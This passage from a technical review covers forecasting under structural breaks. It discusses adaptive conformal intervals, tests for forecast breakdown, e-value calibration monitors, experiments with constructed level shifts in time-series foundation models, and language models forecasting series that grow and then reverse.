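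A long-run guarantee can hold even if every interval just after a break misses. Suppose a break comes every 200 steps and causes 20 misses in a row, followed by 180 successes. The misses lower αₜ from 0.1 to 0.01, and the successes raise it back to 0.1. The long-run miss rate is exactly 10% and the intervals are never infinite, but coverage in the 20 steps after each break is zero.

The guarantee can also hold when the intervals are useless. Suppose a lasting shift is so large that no interval built from old errors reaches the new outcomes, and nobody refreshes the calibration set. After the first 23 misses and a run of infinite intervals, the method settles into a cycle of one finite interval that misses and nine infinite intervals that cover every possible outcome, which gives the intended miss rate of one in ten.

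A larger step size shortens the run of misses. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row are enough to make the interval infinite, and the bound after 500 steps falls from 0.36 to 0.038. But the larger step size also makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow in calm times, much as robust forecasting devices add noise. Under Gibbs and Candès's theory, the step size should be proportional to the square root of the typical shift from one step to the next, which forecasters don't know in advance.

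They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. A GARCH model, refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, produced the forecasts, and the calibration errors came from the same moving window. They show results for four stocks on which the version with a fixed miss rate clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version's coverage fell in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90%. This result depended on measuring errors relative to the predicted volatility. With raw errors, the adaptive version's coverage swung much further from its target.

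However, each coverage figure in this test is an average over 500 trading days. Misses on 20 days in a row, when only two would be expected in that time, would lower the average by just 3.6 percentage points. The test is therefore good evidence about coverage over years but weak evidence about the first weeks of the crisis.

A second test replayed the 2020 US presidential election, with counties reporting one time zone after another. The fixed version's coverage fell whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed near 90% over stretches of 300 counties. In both tests, the method received each outcome before it issued the next interval. Someone who forecasts inflation a year ahead every month issues eleven more intervals before learning that the first one after a break has missed.

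### Predictable switches and unpredictable breaks

A forecaster could adapt sooner by anticipating the change. Sun and Yu (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points*, note that many sudden changes are predictable, such as the shift in electricity demand between day and night or the rise in traffic at rush hour. Their method adds a model that estimates the probability of each of several regimes, and it keeps separate past errors and a separate working miss rate for each one. The final interval combines the intervals for the most probable regimes, adding them in order of probability until the total probability reaches the target coverage. If the model assigns 70% to the daytime regime, 25% to the night-time regime and 5% to a holiday regime, a 90% interval combines the daytime and night-time intervals.

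Sun and Yu's method maintains long-run coverage without assumptions, even if its regime model is bad. Faster adaptation requires the assumption that the predicted switches coincide with the real ones. On three synthetic and three real datasets, they report steadier coverage than existing methods, with intervals of similar width. But the method learns a fixed number of regimes from training data, so it suits a return to known conditions. A structural break can bring new conditions, for which there are no past errors to draw on.

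Fang proves that for any date and any method that always issues finite intervals, an unannounced break at that date can make the interval miss with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This is because the forecaster must issue the interval before seeing the outcome, and the break can move the outcome any distance. Without assumptions about the break, only an infinite interval is safe at every date.

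A guarantee about averages remains possible. Fang's version is stronger than that of adaptive conformal inference in two ways. It concerns the true probability of a miss, whereas the older bound concerns the observed misses, which may be few by luck. It is also anytime-valid, meaning that with high probability the average stays below the target at every date simultaneously, so a user can check it or stop at any time.

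The method abstains, by issuing an infinite interval, whenever the average miss probability could exceed the target if the next interval were certain to miss. With a 10% target, this rules out finite intervals before step 10. The method also needs a margin for luck, because it must infer the true miss probabilities from the observed misses. In one version, this margin is at least 2.45 × ln(5.19/0.05), or about 11.4 misses, at 95% confidence. A 10% target doesn't allow that many misses until step 114, so the method issues only infinite intervals until then.

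Fang also guarantees a rolling average of the miss rate over recent periods, which is closer to what a user wants to know after a break, but this is useful only with long windows. In a seven-day window, a single certain miss brings the average to 14%, so a method with a 10% target could never issue a finite interval.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

If no interval is safe at the moment of a break, the next best thing is to find out quickly that the forecasts have stopped working. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, turned Clements and Hendry's idea of forecast failure into a formal test. They call such a failure a forecast breakdown. For each new forecast they compute a surprise loss, which is its loss (for example, its squared error) minus the average loss in the fitting period. With n new forecasts, the test statistic is

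t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂,

where σ̂ estimates the variability of the surprise losses and allows for uncertainty in the fitting period's average. Suppose the squared error averaged 1 in the fitting period and 1.5 over 100 later forecasts, and σ̂ is 2.5. Then t = 10 × 0.5/2.5 = 2. This is above 1.64, so the test reports a breakdown at the 5% level.

The test does not require a correct model, since it compares a model only with its own past performance. It can also detect a rise in the variance of the noise. But it needs a correction for overfitting, because a model that minimizes its errors on old data will usually do somewhat worse on new data even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. They found some evidence of a breakdown, which they linked to the volatility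 of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set monetary policy.

Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, show that this test can lose its power when a break is large. When the model stays fixed after the fitting period, the test checks whether the average loss changed at a single date, the one separating old data from new. An evaluator has to choose that date without knowing when the break occurred. If the break came earlier, the fitting period includes data from after the break. If there were several breaks, periods of good and bad forecasts fall on both sides of the chosen date.

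Breaks are harder to detect when forecasters keep refitting their models, because losses spike at the break and then fall as the model adapts. A test based on the average loss can miss such a spike. Suppose a forecaster that repeats the latest value makes one large squared error X among 100 new forecasts, and its other losses are negligible. The average surprise loss is X/100, but the same error raises the standard deviation of the losses to about X/10. The test statistic is then about 10 × (X/100)/(X/10) = 1, so the test never detects a breakdown, however large X is.

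In Perron and Yamamoto's simulations, the power of many such tests first rose with the size of the break and then fell, in some cases to zero. The drop was most severe for models that use the previous value of the series as an input. Fitting such a model across a shift in the mean moves its coefficient on the previous value toward 1, so it behaves more like the forecaster that repeats the latest value.

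Perron and Yamamoto recommend keeping the model fixed during the test and searching over many possible dates for both the end of the fitting period and the break. Two tests of this kind were the only ones that never lost power as the breaks grew in any of the designs they tried. Freezing the model makes a break easier to detect, but the result then applies to the frozen model, not to the updating system that people use. A good result on a test of average accuracy shows little about a fast-adapting forecaster's first few errors after a break. Perron and Yamamoto also caution that a detected change is not in itself a reason to abandon a model, since losses can rise just because the shocks have become larger.

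### Betting against a forecaster

These tests are also retrospective, and repeating them as new data arrive makes false alarms accumulate. Even if the forecasts are perfect, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty, so someone who runs a new test every day will have about 18 false alarms a year.

E-values avoid this by treating a test as a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that the forecasts are calibrated, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The e-value is the sceptic's current wealth. If the forecasts are calibrated, no betting strategy makes money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality shows that the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. These are therefore the maximum false-alarm probabilities for alarms set at those levels, however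 often anyone checks.

Suppose a system gives each event in a series a 90% chance, and a sceptic suspects the true chance is 70%. A suitable bet multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, when the event happens and by 0.3/0.1, or 3, when it does not. If 90% is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1. If 70% is right, the wealth grows by about 17% per forecast in the long run and reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 20 forecasts.

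This assumes that the sceptic starts betting when the break comes. If 1,000 well-calibrated forecasts come first, the sceptic loses almost all the money before the break and needs about 780 forecasts after it to raise the alarm. The sceptic can avoid much of this delay by dividing the first dollar among bets that start at different forecasts, with half for a bet that starts at the first, a sixth for one that starts at the second, a twelfth for one that starts at the third, and so on. The share reserved for the 1,001st forecast is tiny, but none of it has been lost when the break comes, and the delay falls to about 110 forecasts. That is still more than five times the delay for a sceptic who knew the date of the break.

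### Calibration monitors and their delays

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduced PITMonitor, which divides its bets among starting dates in this way. Like the common test of calibration, it records the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, but it then ranks each new probability among the earlier ones. While the relation between forecasts and outcomes is stable, every rank is equally likely. After a change, some ranks become more common, and the monitor shifts its bets toward them. It tests only for changes in calibration, so a system that has always been overconfident to the same degree does not set off an alarm.

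Farran tested PITMonitor on artificial data, using a neural network that had learned the relation that held before the change. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The table compares PITMonitor with three older detectors that track the size of the errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of streams with an alarm before the change, and delays are averages, measured in observations.

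| Monitor | False alarms | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, local change that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 |

PITMonitor eventually detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The local change at first affected only part of the input range. HDDM_A detected it in 52.5% of all streams and DDM in 22%. Four other detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of streams.

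ADWIN was better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table, but its false alarm rate of 0.9% applies only to 2,500 observations of one artificial process, and it has no guaranteed limit on false alarms over an unlimited period. PITMonitor has such a limit, but detects changes more slowly as a result. A delay of 77 observations is eleven weeks for a system that issues one forecast a day, and more than six years for one that issues a forecast each month.

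The delay can be even longer after a long stable period, because the monitor has adapted closely to the old patterns. The evidence of a break also weakens over time, since the ranking soon includes many values from after the break. A brief break may therefore end without an alarm. An improvement in calibration can also trigger an alarm, so someone has to check the recorded values to see what kind of change occurred.

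### Inflation forecasts in two crises

In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) applied e-values to real breaks. They made monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland with nine models, refitting each one every month on the data up to that date. They compared the e-values with a standard test of calibration over the full period.

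Bayesian vector autoregressions failed most clearly, with intervals that were too narrow. In the United States, their e-values rose to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶ during the financial crisis of 2008–09, depending on the version and the horizon, but the full-period test found no problem with their one-month forecasts. In the euro area, their e-values stayed low while inflation was stable, then rose sharply in 2021 and 2022. At the three-month horizon, one version crossed the alarm threshold by mid-2021.

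Other alarms came later. The e-value for a dynamic factor model, which summarizes many economic series by a few common movements, was near 1 for most of the euro-area period. It rose sharply only from late 2022, well into the inflation surge, and eventually reached about 10⁷. The full-period test of the same one-month forecasts gave a p-value of 0.815, which is no evidence of a problem.

The sceptic learns from past outcomes which way to bet, which is a weakness when the forecast's fault changes direction. In the 1990s the factor model's US intervals were too wide, and the e-value rose. In the early 2000s they were too narrow, but the e-value fell because the sceptic was still betting that they were too wide. A break often produces this sequence, with intervals that are too wide in calm years and too narrow in the crisis. The e-values of a rolling-mean forecast rose in calm periods and fell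 in 2008–09 and 2021–23.

Forecasts over longer horizons are harder to monitor as well. Twelve-month forecasts issued in successive months overlap, so Grob and colleagues split them into twelve separate series of bets, each with a twelfth of the data. The threshold of evidence needed for a formal alarm also rises by a factor of e × ln(h) for a horizon of h months, from 100 for one-month forecasts to about 675 for twelve-month ones.

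### How many loans, and which ones

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates the right repair. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, and the model's probabilities are all too low, but it may still rank borrowers well by how likely they are to refinance. In that case, only the overall level of the probabilities needs adjusting. If the link between scores and outcomes has changed, the model needs to be reviewed.

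Xu writes the log-odds that a loan is repaid early as α + βθ, where θ is the model's own log-odds, α is the level and β is the slope. The key step is to take the number of early repayments in a month as given and ask which loans they were. Suppose there are two loans, with θ = −3 and θ = −4, and exactly one of them is repaid. The probability that it was the first is

e^(−3β) / (e^(−3β) + e^(−4β)),

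which is 73% if β is 1 and 62% if β is 0.5. The level α has cancelled out, so a wave of refinancing cannot set off an alarm about the slope. The slope is not quite the same as the model's ability to rank loans. Doubling every θ halves the slope and leaves the ranking as it was.

Xu simulated 144 months of data, with 4,000 loans a month and a change that began in month 49. In some simulations, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year. In others, the slope stayed the same while the level rose over two years, and the larger rise roughly tripled the odds of early repayment. The table shows results for two betting monitors, one for the slope and one for the level, and for a conventional chart that adds up deviations in the scores. Xu set each threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate over the 144 months.

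| Monitor | Alarms with no change | Detection of the fall in slope | Median delay | Alarms when only the level rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope monitor | 2.5% | 99% | 45 months | 0% |
| Conventional chart | 4.5% | 100% | 16 months | 81% |
| Level monitor | 8% | 7% | 28 months | 100% |

The slope monitor raised no false alarms when only the level changed, but it took almost four years to detect a real change in slope. Xu had preregistered the aim of halving the delay of the best competing method, and the monitor did not achieve it. A rise in level was much quicker to detect, with median delays of 7 months for the larger rise and 12 months for a smaller one. That is useful if location shifts cause most forecast failures, though even 7 months is a long time to use probabilities that are too low.

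Xu then applied the monitors to American mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025. One model was retrained every January, and another was frozen as it stood in 2015. The level monitor raised an alarm for both in January 2018, two years after monitoring began. The slope monitor with a strict limit on false alarms raised none. A more sensitive rule, which compares slope estimates from different starting dates, signalled a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the retrained model's slope in August 2019. This rule guarantees only an average of at least 20 months between false alarms, but in simulations on the same loans with a constant slope, it raised a false alarm in only about 2% to 4% of runs. Nobody knows whether or when the real slopes changed, so the delay of these alarms can't be measured.

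## Constructed breaks in numerical series

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown break dates by making the break themselves. They choose its date and size. In the best designs, they also keep a copy of the series without the break, so they can measure how much error the break adds.

### One level shift at six positions

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) used this design to test three forecasting methods. They work at Nixtla, which develops the SynForecast software library for generating artificial series. They generated pairs of monthly series, each with 144 observations. Both series in a pair came from the same random numbers, but one contained a lasting level shift of three times the median standard deviation. The two were identical before the shift.

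Each method forecast the final 18 months. Seasonal naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS fits an exponential smoothing model to the whole history. NHITS is a small neural network whose input here was the 18 months before those being forecast. The table shows how much the shift added to each method's mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is its average absolute error divided by that of the seasonal naive method on past data.

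| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the forecast origin | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 36 months before | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 18 months before | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| 6 months before | 1.14 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| 1 month before | 1.62 | 1.44 | 1.90 |
| 6 months after | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| Error without a shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The seasonal naive results depend on how many forecast values repeat months from before the shift. If the shift is six months old, the latest year has six months at the old level and six at the new one. An 18-month forecast uses the old months twice, so 12 of its 18 values miss the shift. If the shift is one month old, 17 of the 18 miss it. The ratio of 17 to 12 is 1.42, the same as the ratio of the errors added by the shift in the two cases. Once the shift is a year old, the method uses only data from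 after it.

AutoETS gives recent observations more weight, so six months of new data are enough to remove most of the error. Because it fits its parameters to the whole history, though, even a shift six years old still costs it a little. NHITS is almost unaffected by shifts that lie well outside its input window, and does badly when the window contains both levels. (Its figure for a shift 18 months back is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.23.)

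The ranking of the methods depends on when the shift occurs. NHITS is the most accurate method without a shift, but six months after one its total error is 2.11, against 0.96 for AutoETS. When the shift comes after the forecast origin, the methods' total errors are nearly equal, at 2.15, 2.09 and 2.05. NHITS has fewer than 200,000 parameters in these tests, and Sprangers and colleagues did not run the experiment on a time-series foundation model.

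### Measured severity and actual harm

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, on real road traffic. They selected shifts already in the data instead of inserting them. In each of three datasets, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one set of road sensors with sensors in another area, for a total of nine settings. Both models forecast 12 steps from the previous 512, without further training.

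They also scored the severity of each shift with three measures that compare the raw readings before and after it. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance that readings must move to turn one distribution into the other. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the third measure is the difference in means. People who monitor forecasting systems use such scores to decide which shifts to investigate first.

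The table shows Wasserstein-1 and the change in mean absolute error for each setting. The first two datasets record speed in miles per hour and the third records vehicles per 15 minutes, so severity is comparable only within a dataset.

| Dataset | Shift | Severity | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekend | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
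| PEMS-BAY | Weekend | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekend | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

In every dataset, the off-peak shift had the highest severity, but both models became more accurate under it. The largest increase in error, 29%, came on LargeST-SD weekends, which ranked lowest in that dataset on all three severity measures. When Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days, the interval for the increase was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 and −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so the TimesFM increase could be chance.

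Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between severity and added error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). This is no evidence that greater severity increases error, but nine settings are too few to show that it reduces error. Some of the apparent improvement reflects easier conditions. When accuracy was measured against a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02. On off-peak LargeST-SD traffic, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third while its relative error rose by 63%, because there were fewer vehicles to count.

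### Why a large shift can be harmless

Both models rescale their input before forecasting, and this explains how a large shift can do no damage. Let x be the input window, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation. The model subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, applies a neural network g, and converts the result back to the original units:

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x).

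Now multiply every value in the window by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x). The rescaled window is

(ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x),

which is exactly what it was before. The network therefore gives the same output, and converting it back gives

f(ax + b) = a·s(x)·g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a·m(x) + b = a·f(x) + b.

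This property is called affine equivariance. If the inputs and outcomes both rise by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error does not change, however large b is. The Wasserstein-1 distance, by contrast, equals the size of b. Bishi and colleagues confirmed the property in the released models. The largest discrepancy was 0.78%, for Chronos-2 after they added 1,000 to every value, and they attribute it to rounding.

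The result protects a forecast only if the shift affects the whole window and the outcomes equally, so for a location shift the protection depends on when the shift occurs. Suppose a series alternates between 9 and 11, and its mean then jumps from 10 to 20.

If the jump came before the start of the window, the model receives only 19s and 21s. After rescaling, these become −1 and 1, as the 9s and 11s did. The forecasts are as accurate as before the jump.

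If the jump falls in the middle of the window, the window's mean is 15 and its standard deviation is 5.1. The latest values are normalized to 0.8 and 1.2, and the ordinary movement between them shrinks from 2 units to 0.4. The algebra no longer guarantees how well the network will forecast. A network that has learned to recognize steps may still forecast well, but one that pulls its forecasts towards the window's mean will forecast too low.

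If the jump comes after the forecast origin, the input is unchanged and so is the forecast. The error is the full 10 units, as it would be for any unchanged model.

Rescaling thus resembles a robust forecasting device, but it is certain to recover only when the last observation from before the break leaves the window. With a window of 512 steps, that takes three weeks for hourly data but almost 43 years for monthly data. The results for NHITS follow the same pattern, but Sprangers and colleagues rescaled each series by its whole history, so the cause is the model's short input window, not the rescaling.

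There is also no protection against a change in the shape of the data, which may explain the weekend failure. On LargeST-SD, 512 steps cover 128 hours, so at noon on a Saturday the window reaches back only to early Monday and contains five weekday rush hours. Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays but only 2% on Sundays, when the window already included a Saturday.

Weekends, however, are recurring regimes, not structural breaks. Forecasters know when the next weekend will come and have data from earlier ones. Bishi and colleagues used this knowledge to switch to the historical average at weekends, which reduced the error from 26.1 vehicles for Chronos-2 to 21.6. Forecasters don't know the date of a structural break in advance, and they have no earlier data for choosing which model to switch to.

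Another experiment in the paper comes closer to a real break. It compared two versions of a traffic model, Graph WaveNet, trained on samples of equal size. The weekend error was 15.4 vehicles when the training data included weekends and 29.3 when it covered only weekdays. The experiment also tested a method, trained on weekdays, for adapting Chronos-2 to each new window as it arrived. The method improved weekday forecasts but raised the weekend error to 27.8.

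### The case against universal models

Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that no amount of scale will make one general model reliable for every kind of time series. They call the attempt a category error because time series, in their view, share only a format. A spike may be a burst of trading in a share price, a heartbeat in a medical recording or friction in a turbine. Images also share rules that preserve meaning, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat if it moves a few pixels to the left.

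Their formal argument starts from symmetries, which are changes to the data that leave a domain's rules intact. A universal model could rely only on symmetries that hold in every domain. They say rescaling is harmless for financial returns but not for heart recordings, where the size of the signal has medical meaning. They conclude that no symmetry holds in every domain. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε then grows like (1/ε)^d, where d is the number of values in the input.

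They also argue that a forecaster that uses only past values cannot foresee outside interventions. Suppose the outcome is h(x) + u, where x is the history and u is the effect of an intervention unrelated to it. The best possible forecast is h(x) plus the average of u. Its mean squared error is the variance of u, which more data about x cannot reduce.

This second argument is sound, but it applies to every method that uses only past values, including the specialized models that Dai and colleagues prefer. In the SynForecast experiment, a shift after the forecast origin hurt all three methods about equally. Dai and colleagues accept that the bound can look like a tautology, but they value it as an answer to the belief that a large enough model would learn the distribution of all future interventions.

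In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Jerome and Simon (2026) found that general models often beat classical methods, so the argument from symmetries is too strong. Its worst-case formula calls for around 10⁵¹² examples when the input has 512 values and the error is 0.1, which implies that a general model should be useless. They compared six pretrained models, used without further training, with four classical methods on 30 datasets. The best pretrained model beat the best classical method on 16 datasets, whether the classical methods trained on 2% of the available data or all of it, though on three of the 16 its lead was under 5% when they had all the data. On six other datasets, a classical method caught up with at most 5% of the data, and on the remaining eight it needed at least 20%.

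Dai and colleagues attribute good benchmark results partly to memorization and to test data that were present in pretraining. This can't be the whole explanation. Sprangers and colleagues describe TempoPFN, a model that had no real series to memorize because it was trained only on artificial ones. On GIFT-Eval, a broad public benchmark, it still outperforms most models trained on real data.

The argument goes wrong in moving from exact symmetries to useful ones. A pattern can help in most domains without holding in all of them, and many series are smooth or seasonal. Rescaling is an example. The height of a heartbeat on a recording matters for a diagnosis, but a forecasting model can rescale the recording, predict its continuation and convert the prediction back to the original units. Dai and colleagues concede that broad pretraining is useful when a new series has little history, and that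 related domains such as traffic and electricity demand can share a model.

Specialized models sometimes outperform foundation models. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) tested three foundation models on artificial waves and on two years of one household's electricity use. The models forecast simple regular waves well and irregular ones much less accurately. On the household data, a network with under 50,000 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28, against 4.49 for a version of TimesFM fine-tuned on the same data. The gap is small and comes from a single home. In a separate test with the same input and forecast lengths, the foundation model TiReX had an error of 3.78 without any fine-tuning.

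Success on broad benchmarks shows that general models can learn something useful across domains, but not how they perform after a break, because a few bad periods may have little effect on an average that includes many calm ones.

### Measuring time to recovery

For this reason, Dai and colleagues want time to recovery to replace accuracy on fixed benchmarks as the main measure. They define it as

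TTR = min{k ≥ 1 : E(t + k) ≤ E₀},

where t is the date of the break, E(t + k) is the error k steps later, and E₀ is the average error in a stable period before the break. They report no experiments with it. An example with two forecasters shows how it works.

| Forecaster | Error before the break | Errors 1 to 6 steps after the break | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10, 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1 | 5 steps |
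| B | 4 | 10, 7, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 steps |

B recovers sooner only because it was less accurate before the break. A is at least as accurate at every step, and its errors over the six steps total 22.5, compared with 33 for B. An evaluation should report time to recovery alongside the error before the break and the total error during the recovery.

A second problem is that random noise can make a model seem to recover when it hasn't adapted. In the earlier worked example, the mean jumps by 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that never adapts has an average absolute error of 0.8 before the break. After the break, there is a 1.4% chance at each step that noise cancels enough of the shift to bring the error below 0.8. Under the definition, this model therefore has an even chance of counting as recovered within 50 steps. Dai and colleagues note that a volatile model might recover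 by luck, and suggest also measuring the share of breaks that a system detects. A simpler fix is to require the average error over several steps to return to its old level.

A measure of recovery must also allow for some remaining error. In the SynForecast results, AutoETS removes most of the added error within six months, but six years after the shift its error is still about 9% higher than in the series without the shift, so by a strict standard it never recovers. Seasonal naive recovers completely after 12 months, although AutoETS is more accurate throughout.

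### Breaks that are not real

Adapting quickly to an apparent break is a mistake when the break is only a bad measurement. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *TS-Fault*, using 21 models and six datasets of energy, electricity load and weather. They corrupted a part of the 336-step input that the forecast depended on heavily, and left the 96 values to be forecast unchanged. A model did well if it still forecast those values accurately.

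The tests used four kinds of fault. Two were brief: a spike with distorted timing, and a disturbance that broke the usual relation between several series. Neither raised any model's error by more than 18% in the median test. The other two simulated a lasting change. In one, the trend, seasonal pattern and noise shifted to a new regime while blocks of data went missing. In the other, a faulty sensor corrupted the readings of the sensors that depended on it.

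The imitation regime change had enormous effects. The table shows the median increase in squared error.

| Model | Squared error on clean data | Increase under a false regime change |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 0.73 | 9% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 0.68 | 26% |
| N-BEATS | 0.45 | 15,000% |
| Repeat the last value | 1.24 | 27,000% |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 46,000% |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 69,000% |
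| TimesFM | 0.52 | 87,000% |

The three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, were the most fragile under these faults. On clean data they ranked 2nd, 11th and 13th of the 21 models in accuracy, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as the most accurate. Across all models, those that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.54.

The test rewards a model for giving little weight to recent data. As with intercept correction, the right weight depends on whether the latest change is a measurement error or a real shift, and TS-Fault scores only the first case. A model that always forecast the long-run average would look perfectly robust here but fail after a real location shift. The rule that repeats the last value adapts to a real shift in one step, but its median increase here is 27,000%. The low figures for the recurrent networks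 therefore don't show that they would handle a structural break well. The false regime change also combines altered values with missing ones, so the results do not show which of the two caused the increases.

### Warnings that the models do not use

A series that moves before the one being forecast could warn of a break. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested whether Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto can use such a warning. They gave each model a second series, an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its last 48 values were the ones the model had to forecast.

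The models made little use of the second series. On random walks, Chronos-2's error was 1.02 times that of repeating the last value when it was not given the second series, and 0.98 times when it was. The same weakness appeared in river data from two points on the Delaware, where changes upstream reach the lower point about 14 hours later. The upstream data cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24%, but cut that of Chronos-2 by only 6%.

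Castle and colleagues concluded that a break driver helps only if it jumps early enough, but for these foundation models even an early jump may not be enough. The limitation comes partly from training, because Chronos-2 improved when Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned it on this task. It also forecast almost perfectly when they gave it the second series' values for the future dates in advance. An analyst who knows the lag could therefore shift the warning series forward by that amount before giving it to the model.

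The same tests showed that forecasts were pulled towards the past mean. On trends and periodic patterns, between 66% and 80% of the three models' forecasts missed in the direction of the historical mean, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The forecasts also moved only about half as much from step to step as the true values, and they fell behind exponential growth. After a location shift inside the input window, this pull would keep forecasts too close to the old level.

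### From an inserted break to a real one

Paired series give strong evidence about cause. In the SynForecast experiment, the two versions differ only in the shift, so the shift must account for the extra error. The traffic audit cannot separate a regime's effect from its difficulty in this way, which is why its correlation changed when Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy against a historical average.

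The choice of method depends on how often breaks happen, which has to be estimated from real-world data rather than from an experiment that inserts them. The error of NHITS is 0.09 lower than that of AutoETS without a shift, and 1.15 higher with a shift six months old. If these were the only two situations, AutoETS would have the lower average error whenever more than about one forecast in 14 followed such a shift.

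Real breaks may also differ from constructed ones. The shift in SynForecast is a single clean step of known size in an artificial series. A financial crisis moves many series at once over several months, and governments respond while it is under way. Zhao and colleagues modelled their faults on documented failures, but they acknowledge that they constructed the faults and did not collect them from incident logs.

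A clean step may be unusually easy for foundation models to handle. According to Sprangers and colleagues, the artificial series used to train TimesFM include step functions. A model could learn to recognize abrupt steps from such examples and still fail when a real change arrives gradually, in data that statistical agencies later revise.

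## Language models and growth that reverses

Most constructed breaks in numerical series are jumps from one level to another. In an epidemic, a housing bubble or a hyperinflation, the series instead grows faster and faster, then reverses. In May 2026 Merrill and colleagues published a study of how language models forecast such series. The more capable models did better on the Brier score but, at long horizons, worse on CRPS.

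The study covered 29 models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. Each model forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a future value. Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks, and correlated each model's rank on this index with its rank on average CRPS. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The 95% intervals show how much a correlation depends on the choice of models.

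### Simulated worlds

The first tests used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. In the method described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), computer-controlled civilizations play to turn 60, and software then writes a report of about 300 lines on their cities, treasuries, technologies and history. The forecaster sees only this report and predicts values 30 to 210 turns later. The game then continues and provides the correct answers. Each game world is new, so its outcome cannot have appeared in any model's training text. The nine models that Lee and colleagues checked made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60, so misreading the report does not explain the forecasting errors.

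For forecasts 30 turns ahead, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67. For forecasts 210 turns ahead, it was −0.42, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

The reversal was strongest for quantities that often collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds, and their correlation at 210 turns was −0.46. Territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of worlds, and their correlations were −0.36, −0.12 and −0.10. The correlation for technologies, which a civilization cannot lose, was +0.22. Only the treasury result was statistically significant individually. The combined correlation for territory, population and the number of cities was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

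### Separating the growth from the crash

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues also generated 50 artificial epidemics. In their model, the number of new infections each day is

β × S × I / N,

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infectious, N the population and β the transmission rate. Cases grow exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%. The language models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62 (−0.83 to −0.26).

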